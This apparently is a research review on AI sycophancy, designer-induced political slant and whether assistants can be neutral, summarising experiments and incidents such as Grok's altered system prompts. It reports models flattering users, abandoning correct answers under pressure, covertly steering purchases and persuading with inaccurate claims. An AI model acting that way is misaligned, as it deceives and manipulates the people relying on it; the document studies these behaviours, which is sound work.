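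The other differences are less certain. Triples that contradicted the guess did not lead to significantly more discoveries than triples that fitted it. This may be because someone who guesses "increases by 2" and then sees 2-8-14 can switch to "increasing even numbers", whereas a random sequence would probably contradict that guess too. The chatbot told to be enthusiastic (third row) did no worse than the default one, so the choice of examples may do more damage than the praise.

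In the group with random triples, 16.1 percent of participants dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the group whose triples fitted their guesses. If the people who left were mostly those making no progress, the 29.5 percent success rate is too high. But the gap between the groups is too large for this to explain. Even if a fifth of the random-triples group had left and all of them would have failed, the success rate would still be about 24 percent.

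It's harder to know how far the result extends. The task took about five minutes, paid $1.10 and concerned a rule that nobody cared about. It also suits the theory, because the true rule is broader than most people's guesses, and examples that fit a guess teach the least in that case. The experiment also doesn't show why the default chatbot picked fitting examples. Batista and Griffiths list several possible explanations, including that the model was trained for approval, that it took a stated guess as a request to check it, and that it was simply continuing the conversation in the most consistent way.

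### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues studied people's quarrels with each other, where the stakes are higher. They first gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time on average. The forum's members have their own norms, and the models are from the GPT-4o generation, but that is still a high rate of support.

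In the main experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic model that endorsed their behaviour or one that disapproved of it. Those who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make some other repair. Two experiments with imagined conflicts and 1,605 participants found larger effects. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of participants in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent in the other. This is probably because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

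The participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the endorsement and how much from the disapproval. They explain that they tried neutral replies, but readers often took these as approval. The experiments also measured intentions, and some participants who felt unwilling to apologise on the day may have apologised later.

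Sycophancy affects political opinions similarly. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. After brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them than after conversations with one that challenged them. Given the choice, they preferred the sycophantic chatbot, and they considered it unbiased but the challenging one highly biased. These results suggest that we can't rely on users to notice slanted answers and switch to another chatbot.

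Rathje and colleagues also separated the effects of two things that usually occur together, the chatbot's one-sided choice of facts and its validation. The one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while the validation made them enjoy the conversation. Batista and Griffiths' theory would predict this difference, since a hand-picked fact appears to carry evidence while a compliment carries none.

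In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 616 participants, people talked aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far. The model was sycophantic in almost every conversation, but the sycophancy had no association with how much people changed their minds. It affected only how they felt about the conversation. This may not contradict the other results, because the researchers were coding the model's social manner, such as whether it softened its disagreement so much that the user's view went unchallenged, and they treated its arguments separately. There were also few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. The study is therefore decent evidence that a flattering manner does little to change opinions by itself, but weaker evidence about an assistant that also selects its facts to suit the user.

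People often can't tell when a chatbot is just going along with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the first, the students performed worse, corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs and spent more time following useless advice. Yet 71 percent noticed no difference between the two, and they rated both as equally helpful. The sample is tiny, but most of the students missed the difference even though a faulty program gives much clearer feedback than a political opinion does.

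Over time, agreement from a machine may also make other people seem less appealing. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. They ran five studies with 3,075 participants, and one of the studies lasted three weeks. If they are right, the tenant could come to avoid the friend who would have asked her whether rent control works.

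### The models of late 2026

Developers have known for years that AI systems tend to agree with the person asking. Some recent models resist this well, but others don't, and the results depend heavily on how the user pressures them.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one part of the study, a model read a short first-person story and judged whether the action in it was wrong. The researchers then replayed the conversation with and without one extra line from the user, and compared how often the model changed its verdict. This is a version of the user swap, since only the user's words vary.

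The user pushed back in two main ways, either stating the opposite opinion or disputing the answer without offering an alternative. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of switching answers by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 5. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose more after the challenge (22 points) than after the opinion (13 points), and Claude Opus 5's hardly changed. The models' ranking on stated opinions was essentially uncorrelated with their ranking on challenges. A developer could therefore report excellent results on one kind of pressure even if its model often changes its answers under the other.

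Users' opinions swayed models most on questions the models answered inconsistently. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same question many times without any pressure. The user's opinion had an effect nearly 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers varied than on questions where it always gave the same answer. On the ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's answers were most evenly split, a confident opinion raised its switching rate by 92 points. People tend to ask assistants difficult questions, so an average over mostly easy ones will understate the effect they encounter.

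The stories have no correct answers, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, but a model that changes its verdict because of an opinion given without reasons is sycophantic in this report's sense. Huang and Zhang used arithmetic, which does have right answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers would treat the two alike. In other tests, too, factual topics only partly protected against sycophancy. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, six models adapted their answers to the prompt even on subjects such as physics and mathematics, although some of those prompts explicitly asked the model to support or challenge a view.

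### Can a model stop agreeing and still listen?

If the tenant quotes a clause in her city's rent rules that the assistant overlooked, the assistant should change its answer. A developer who trains it to resist users might also train it to resist her when she is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this danger is inherent, because a model that defers to a mistaken user is revising its answer in light of new information, as it usually should. Its error is giving too much weight to the user's unsupported claim.

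Researchers gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a sentence supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the false claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But they followed it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, and this tendency grew as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models that switched mostly chose the source's answer.

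The researchers also told the models who would read the answer, either the user or only an independent grader whom the user would never see. The user's mistake influenced the answer about as much in both cases, whereas a person who flatters her boss usually stops when the boss is not there.

That result counts against the idea that a model is seeking approval in the moment. Preference training could still be a cause, because a model that learned from raters to give the user's claims extra weight could keep doing so regardless of who is reading. The theory also fits mistakes of fact better than it fits the quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' work, where the user often makes no new claim about the world and just wants to hear that she behaved well.

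The practical objection concerns what happens when developers suppress sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted a suggestion when it came from the user and when it came from a source described as trustworthy. This time, half the suggestions were wrong, and half were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent of the suggestions from users and 98 percent of those from sources described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 and 27 percent, respectively.

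Opus 5 does much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone. But if right and wrong suggestions count equally in that 27 percent, Opus 5 rejected at least 46 percent of the valid corrections from sources it had reason to trust, even if it accepted no false ones. By the same arithmetic, Sonnet 5 accepted at least 56 percent of users' false suggestions, so neither model was good at telling when it should change its mind.

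The same thing happened within individual models. When models were told to resist the user's opinions, they also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The drop in sycophancy correlated closely with the drop in accepting corrections (0.87 for the leading models). In open models, whose weights anyone can edit, the researchers deleted a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. The models kept most of their general ability but became less responsive to reliable corrections.

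The objection is right about these methods, but they are blunt. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tried a more specific method on contested yes-or-no questions. They divided how often a model gave a particular answer when the user leaned toward it by how often it gave that answer when the user leaned away, then took the base-10 logarithm. A score of 0 means the user's lean made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when the user favoured it.

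Telling a model "Do not be sycophantic" was unreliable. It helped somewhat with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and it helped least when the user sounded most certain. Showing the model ten worked examples was more effective. In these, the model considers what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, then what it would answer if it ignored the user's assumption, before deciding. With confident users, the examples reduced Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 (a 25-fold difference) to 0.02. But they overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict confident users and now did so more.

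Bhalla and Gligorić report that their method did not suppress the models' response to genuine evidence, which suggests that the trade-off isn't inevitable. But they used older models and one-word answers, so it would be worth testing the method on Shapira and colleagues' questions, which require a model to accept good corrections as well as resist bad ones. If a developer measures only resistance, an assistant that ignores all corrections could score very well.

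The method in effect has the model perform the user swap on itself. If this works, the tenant's opinion no longer decides the answer, though the developer's opinion still might.

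## How do the designer's own preferences reach users, and how far do they move them?

Even if an assistant ignores the tenant's opinion about rent control, choices made before she asks can slant its answer. The developer chose the text that the model learned from and the kinds of answer that training rewarded, and a business may have added instructions.

Designers sometimes intend a model's slant, but often nobody does, and it comes from the training text or the raters' tastes. A slant that appears in default answers although nobody asked for it is a *latent bias*. Whether anyone intended a slant matters most for how to fix it. A company can delete an instruction in minutes, but it can't remove a slant the model learned from millions of documents by deleting a single line.

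### Nineteen models describe the same politicians

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in up to six languages. Each prompt took the form "Tell me about Edward Snowden" and gave no hint that the researchers were interested in politics. They then gave each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how the writer seemed to feel about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They preferred this to a political questionnaire because models answer questionnaires inconsistently, and because a plain request for information is closer to what users normally type.

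To show the combined effect of language and origin, Buyl and colleagues compare Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese with American companies' models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably. Language explains part of this, because the same model gave different assessments in different languages. But the researchers also found differences by the developer's region, which they take as a sign that design choices matter too, such as which texts a company selects and how it carries out preference training. They did not investigate which choices were responsible, because most developers publish too little about how they build their models.

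The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. That fits what many people assume about the two companies, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came out close to Grok, and Meta's close to Gemini, which is not how most people would have grouped the companies in 2024. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so part of the gap between two models may come from how they interpreted a description rather than how they wrote it.

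### When the slant comes from a government's press

Researchers can more easily show where a slant comes from when they can retrain the model themselves. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched a large open collection of web text, of the sort developers train on, for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. In the Chinese-language part, about 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) shared long passages with such material, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

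The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese text, on news articles that the government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web text, so neither the language nor the subject matter fully explains the result. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

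Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial model, but they can look for signs of the same effect. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. They found that models answering in a country's own language portrayed its government more favourably where the state had more control over the media. This is a correlation, and the researchers accept that each of their findings, taken alone, could have a more benign explanation. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, has since reported that newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases at higher rates than the models in the paper. This suggests that the material is still in the training data, though a model that can complete a phrase won't necessarily give answers with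 the same slant.

There is no sign that anyone at Meta or OpenAI wanted Llama or GPT-3.5 to favor the Chinese government, so the slant did not begin as the designer's aim. But once a developer knows about a slant, leaving it in place is partly a choice. A designer who cared more about the problem would filter the training text or correct the model's answers, and users would come away with a different view. As it is, someone who asks about Chinese politics in Chinese gets the government's preferred account without being told where it came from.

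### Grok's instructions in 2025

A system prompt can change a model's answers much faster than new training data can. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users in public on the social network X. In May 2025 it began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

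Over the 4 July weekend, xAI openly updated Grok's published prompt, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI apologised, but blamed a separate update to its code on 7 July. It said this update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions and was live for 16 hours (Engadget, 2025, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

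Outsiders can do little to check how much each set of instructions contributed. A congressional task force pressed xAI on this in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), released by Senator Hickenlooper's office. The task force asked how xAI had reviewed the May and July updates before release, and what checks it had added after May to stop people from changing the prompt without review.

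xAI never said that it wanted what Grok wrote, so these incidents are not clear examples of a company promoting its views. They do show how little it takes. Someone with access to the prompt could change what a chatbot told the public about a political topic within hours, without retraining the model. People noticed because the results were crude. If the instruction had been to mention construction costs first whenever rent control came up, the change might have lasted much longer. The incidents also provide no evidence of whether Grok's posts changed anyone's mind.

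### An assistant with something to sell

Companies also have a more ordinary reason to slant answers, which is to sell things. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) built a shopping assistant on GPT-4 that talked participants through a choice between two products. They told it to favour one product subtly, but not to lie. They estimate that 36 percent of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. Of all participants, 39 percent did not notice the bias. The assistant also influenced those who did notice, though somewhat less.

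The 36 percent compares a push toward one product with a push toward the other, which makes the effect of each push look bigger than it is. Let $p_A$ be the share of people who choose product A when the assistant favours A, $p_B$ the share who choose A when it favours B, and $p_0$ the share who would choose A after talking to an impartial assistant. Then

$$(p_A - p_0) + (p_0 - p_B) = p_A - p_B = 0.36,$$

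so, whatever $p_0$ is, the two pushes moved an average of 18 percent of participants each. That is still a lot for a simple chatbot that was not allowed to lie. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment was spending money, and real buyers might be more careful.

An assistant can also influence a purchase through the questions it asks. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of an assistant that helps someone find a restaurant by asking whether they prefer meat or fish, then whether they want somewhere elegant or informal. Each question is reasonable, but together they can determine where the person eats. The assistant's power is limited because the user still makes the final choice. If it always suggested the most expensive option first, many people would ignore it. Banchio therefore argues that an assistant that doesn't know a user's tastes steers more reliably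 if it varies its questions and suggestions. This variation could also make the steering harder for outsiders to detect from a handful of transcripts.

Chatbots already carried advertising when Werner and colleagues wrote in 2024. Microsoft had begun to flag advertisements in its chatbot, and OpenAI had a partnership with the media company Axel Springer that, they wrote, would direct ChatGPT users looking for news to Axel Springer's outlets. They saw no clear consensus on what counts as an advertisement in a conversation or how to show it to users. A company can label a sponsored link, but it is harder to know where to put a label when an assistant leads a user to the sponsor's product through three sensible questions.

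### What a slanted chatbot does to opinions

To learn how far a chatbot's political slant moves people, researchers need to give similar people chatbots with different slants and compare the results. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a GPT-3.5 chatbot with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants could ask what they liked, and exchanged about five messages with the chatbot on average.

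In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About 80 percent of first messages just asked what the topic was. On conservative topics, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more supportive than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal chatbot became less supportive than Republicans who used the neutral one. The effects were larger on topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, where the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one, in both parties.

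The liberal chatbot had no more effect on those topics than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. Fisher and colleagues suggest that partisans often lack a settled position on obscure issues. The neutral chatbot might also have had a latent bias, or people might simply have liked the policies once they understood them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that talking to a chatbot instructed to be neutral can still shift people's opinions.

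In the other task, participants played a mayor who had to divide money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. After talking to the conservative chatbot, Democrats moved about 8 percent of the budget from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved about as much in the opposite direction. These are changes from each person's first budget, but 12 of the 16 comparisons with the neutral group were also statistically significant.

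The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral chatbot, such as repetition and appeals to values, but emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents.

Fisher and colleagues also asked participants whether they knew more about AI than most people. Those who said they did seemed slightly harder to influence, but the evidence is weak, with one clear result for Democrats on conservative topics and two borderline results from the budget task. The researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain the pattern. Of the people given a slanted chatbot, 54 percent noticed the slant, but noticing it made no detectable difference to how much they were influenced.

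### Accurate summaries that lean

Fisher and colleagues told their chatbots to be partisan, but most people use assistants without such instructions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether default answers can shift opinions too. They asked 1,912 Americans to read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, while others read GPT-4o's default summaries or ones it wrote with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

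Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| What participants read | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o summaries with a conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia summaries | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o's default summaries | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o summaries with a liberal framing | 3.67 |

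The default summaries moved readers by a tenth of a point compared with Wikipedia, a small effect of 0.14 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and we pick one reader of each version at random, the reader of GPT-4o's summary will be the more liberal of the two about 54 percent of the time. The effect is also somewhat fragile, since it was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analysed each group separately.

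The experiment shows that two accurate sources left people with slightly different opinions, but it can't show which source was slanted, because Wikipedia isn't a perfectly neutral baseline. In further checks, GPT-4o tended to use a liberal framing for many similar events, even when the researchers did not ask it to write as a historian. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI wanted this framing.

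The liberal and conservative framings were both accurate accounts of the same events by the same model, but their readers' average opinions ended up 0.31 points apart, on either side of the Wikipedia readers. People can learn a true fact without being steered, but that doesn't explain this gap, because the same evidence was available for both accounts. The difference in opinion came from what each version emphasised, which the person who wrote the prompt had decided. As with Batista and Griffiths' selected examples, readers who don't know that somebody chose the emphasis may take the account for a fair sample.

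Still, the objection is right that people can change their minds without being steered, so we can't use the size of a persuasive effect to tell how much of it is steering.

### Models told to persuade

The larger effects come from experiments in which researchers explicitly told the model to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Under average conditions, agreement was 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 15.2 points.

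GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41 percent further when they talked with it than when they read a 200-word message it had written.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared ways of making a model more persuasive, and checked what each did to the accuracy of its claims.

| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same |
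| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive replies (open models) | +2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 points | 10 to 16 points fewer accurate claims in the two most persuasive models |

In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, although many people worry that AI systems will persuade us by tailoring arguments to each person. Post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, could matter much more. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet one was considerably more persuasive. The experiment does not show what OpenAI changed between them, or whether the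 company was trying to affect persuasion.

The reward model in the third row resembles the one in preference training, but Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A sponsor with a modest budget could do the same, and users would see only the selected replies.

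Instructing the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence persuaded participants more than any other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to their moral values. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims became less accurate as their number grew. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

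The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points. Under those conditions, a model made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation, with 16 percent inaccurate. A participant would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasiveness after controlling for the total number of claims. This suggests that fact-checking would make persuasive systems more accurate without making them much less persuasive, and a designer could still choose which true claims they present.

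### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured opinions immediately after people had talked to a chatbot or read its text. A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. GPT-4o had initially moved people by about 10 points, so roughly 4 points were left, which is still a lot for one short conversation.

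There is no comparable evidence for latent bias. Daniel Karell, the senior researcher on the history study, says in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but could compound if someone often uses chatbots for factual information. Tijl De Bie, who worked on the study of 19 models, says in Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that small effects could matter because so many people will use these systems. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither study tested them. A small effect might build up with repetition, or it might fade between conversations as people read and hear other things. To find out, researchers would have to assign people assistants with different slants and follow them for months.

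### From opinions to actions

A chatbot can also get people to act without changing their opinions much. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 people in the UK talk with models that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A control group talked to a model about a non-political topic.

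The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants also became more likely to direct a donation to the organisation behind the petition. Support for the petition itself rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, less than any of the other seven strategies. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but with only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and 8 in the other, they could have missed a weak one. The two effects may have differed because they occurred in different people. Opinions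 changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had.

So looking only at someone's final view will miss some of a designer's influence. A tenant who already supports rent control might sign a petition for it because a campaign wanted her signature and its chatbot asked persuasively. Her action would depend on what the designer wanted, even though her view hadn't changed.

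Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier randomised experiments on petitions. The chatbots' effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiments differ a lot from one another. Signing a petition also takes little effort, so the results may not extend to actions that take more.

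Participants in both sets of persuasion experiments were paid, and few people may choose to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a campaign's chatbot. The designer of a popular assistant doesn't have this problem, because people already come to the assistant with questions. Shu and colleagues made the only direct measurement here of how an ordinary assistant affects political opinions. They found a shift of a tenth of a point, which would be 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is about a quarter of the average effect in the 2025 persuasion experiments, although the topics and comparison groups differed and Shu's participants only read a summary. None of these experiments tested an assistant that people already consult every day and that its designer has quietly trained to persuade them.

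## Can an answer to a contested question be neutral?

If slanted assistants shift people's opinions, an obvious remedy is to require neutral ones, which don't favour one side of a contested question. The US government now asks for this in its contracts, and OpenAI and Anthropic ask for something similar in their own rules. But people disagree about what counts as favouring a side, so an answer that is neutral by one definition can be slanted by another.

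### Aim, reasons and effect

An answer is neutral in its *aim* if nobody designed it to help one side. It is neutral in its *reasons* if it doesn't rest on the claim that one side has a better idea of how to live. It is neutral in its *effect* if it doesn't help one side more than the other. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) take these distinctions from political philosophy, where they mostly concern the state, and apply them to AI developers.

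Suppose the tenant asks what rent control has done in her city, and the one good study found that builders put up fewer rental flats because of it. An assistant that reports this accurately is neutral in its aim, because nobody meant to help landlords, and in its reasons, because the answer contains no view about who deserves what. The answer isn't neutral in its effect, because people who read it will generally think less of rent control.

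Suppose a designer funded by landlords sees that the landlords' side is ahead in the polls a month before a referendum on rent control, and tells its assistant to decline all questions about it until the vote. The designer's aim is not neutral, because it chose refusal to protect that lead, even though the assistant's polite refusals give no reasons, biased or otherwise.

An assistant can avoid steering people without being neutral in effect. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that an assistant that never changed anyone's political opinion would have to withhold the facts most likely to do so. A neutral aim matters more than a neutral effect, but it isn't enough, because a latent bias can move readers unintentionally, as GPT-4o's summaries of the Seattle strike may have done.

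### Facts, values and the middle

It helps to separate the factual part of a contested question from the part about values. If nine out of ten good studies found that rent control reduced construction, an answer that gave each finding one paragraph would leave the tenant thinking that researchers are evenly split. This is *false balance*, treating a weak view as though it were as credible as a strong one. But no number of studies can settle whether a city owes more to its present tenants or to people who would like to move there, so it makes sense to give each side of that question a full hearing.

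The factual and value parts of a contested question don't separate cleanly. Stray and colleagues note that people's values affect which sources and methods they trust, and that learning about a policy's consequences can change their values. A tenants' union and a landlords' association might each reject the other's favourite study. Even so, an answer that separates facts from values lets a tenant see which of her disagreements with a landlord more evidence could settle.

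Recommending the midpoint between two sides is not neutral, because a moderate view is also a political position. If tenants want to freeze rents and landlords want to raise them by 10 percent a year, an assistant that recommends 5 percent has sided with the moderates. Its recommendation also depends on what each side demands. If the tenants start asking for a 4 percent cut, the midpoint falls to 3 percent, even though the evidence about housing has not changed.

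Refusing to answer also has consequences. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, and that a refusal can keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A partial answer can also mislead. In their example, someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the assistant replies that schools currently get 30 percent. The person may take this fact as an endorsement of the figure.

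### The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues conclude, partly on theoretical grounds, that nobody can build a fully neutral assistant. They argue that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it can't be neutral about those, and that taking a moderate view or staying silent is still taking a side. They also argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because a designer's intentions are hidden and the consequences of an answer are uncertain.

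They also give technical reasons. The training text and the raters are both biased, and because a model's output is partly random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

These arguments differ in strength. Because neutrality depends on tolerance, an assistant can't be neutral between people who accept open discussion and people who reject it. But if the tenant and the landlord both accept it, an assistant could be neutral between them. Fisher and colleagues allow that neutrality of reasons may be possible for anyone who accepts its underlying values. The difficulty of knowing a designer's intentions makes an assistant harder to check, but it doesn't show that every assistant is slanted. The argument about inaction is harder to answer, because an assistant must either respond or not, and either choice can help somebody.

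Every answer is somewhat slanted, but some slants are better than others. Fisher and colleagues make this point, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". The experiment on historical summaries supports their view. None of its four versions was perfectly neutral, but the gap between readers of the two deliberately slanted versions was about three times the gap between readers of Wikipedia and of GPT-4o's default summaries. If we gave up on neutrality because perfection is impossible, we would have no reason to prefer the smaller gap.

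Whether one answer is more neutral than another depends on the measure we choose, and different measures can give different results. An assistant that refuses to discuss rent control expresses fewer opinions than one that presents both sides, but it may do more to protect the status quo. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight approximations to neutrality, each with its own drawbacks. Some apply to a single answer, some to a system's behaviour across many conversations, and one to the whole market of AI systems.

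| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need |
| Answer | Avoidance | Giving related information but no direct answer | Can confuse users or seem to endorse something |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long answers, false balance and disputes over what is reasonable |
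| Answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Responding consistently, whoever asks and whichever side the topic favours | Less personal help |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Can reinforce that bias |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's biases and their likely sources | The biases remain and can still influence people |
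| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different slants | Contradictory answers, unsafe systems and unequal opportunities for different views |

Uniform neutrality includes the user swap, so an assistant that argued against rent control with everyone would still pass. Fisher and colleagues compare the opposite policy, reflective neutrality, to a therapist who repeats a patient's thought to stay neutral. It treats the tenant and the landlord equally in one sense, because each hears their own opinion back, but it is hard to distinguish from sycophancy. A designer who adopts it to keep them both as customers is steering them.

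Neutrality through diversity draws on the idea of a marketplace in which good ideas beat bad ones. Fisher and colleagues define it mathematically as enough variance among different systems' answers to the same question. But answers can vary a lot and still all lean the same way, as they would if five assistants ranged from mildly to fiercely opposed to rent control. Even if the market covered every opinion, users would still have to consult systems they disagree with. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, so most people in a varied market might just hear their own opinions repeated.

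### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues think an AI system that people consult about politics should be neutral for the same reason a mediator in a conflict should, which is that both sides need to trust it. So they define a neutral answer by how people on the two sides of an issue react to it. Researchers can measure neutrality defined this way, and the definition doesn't require every issue to fit on a single left-to-right scale.

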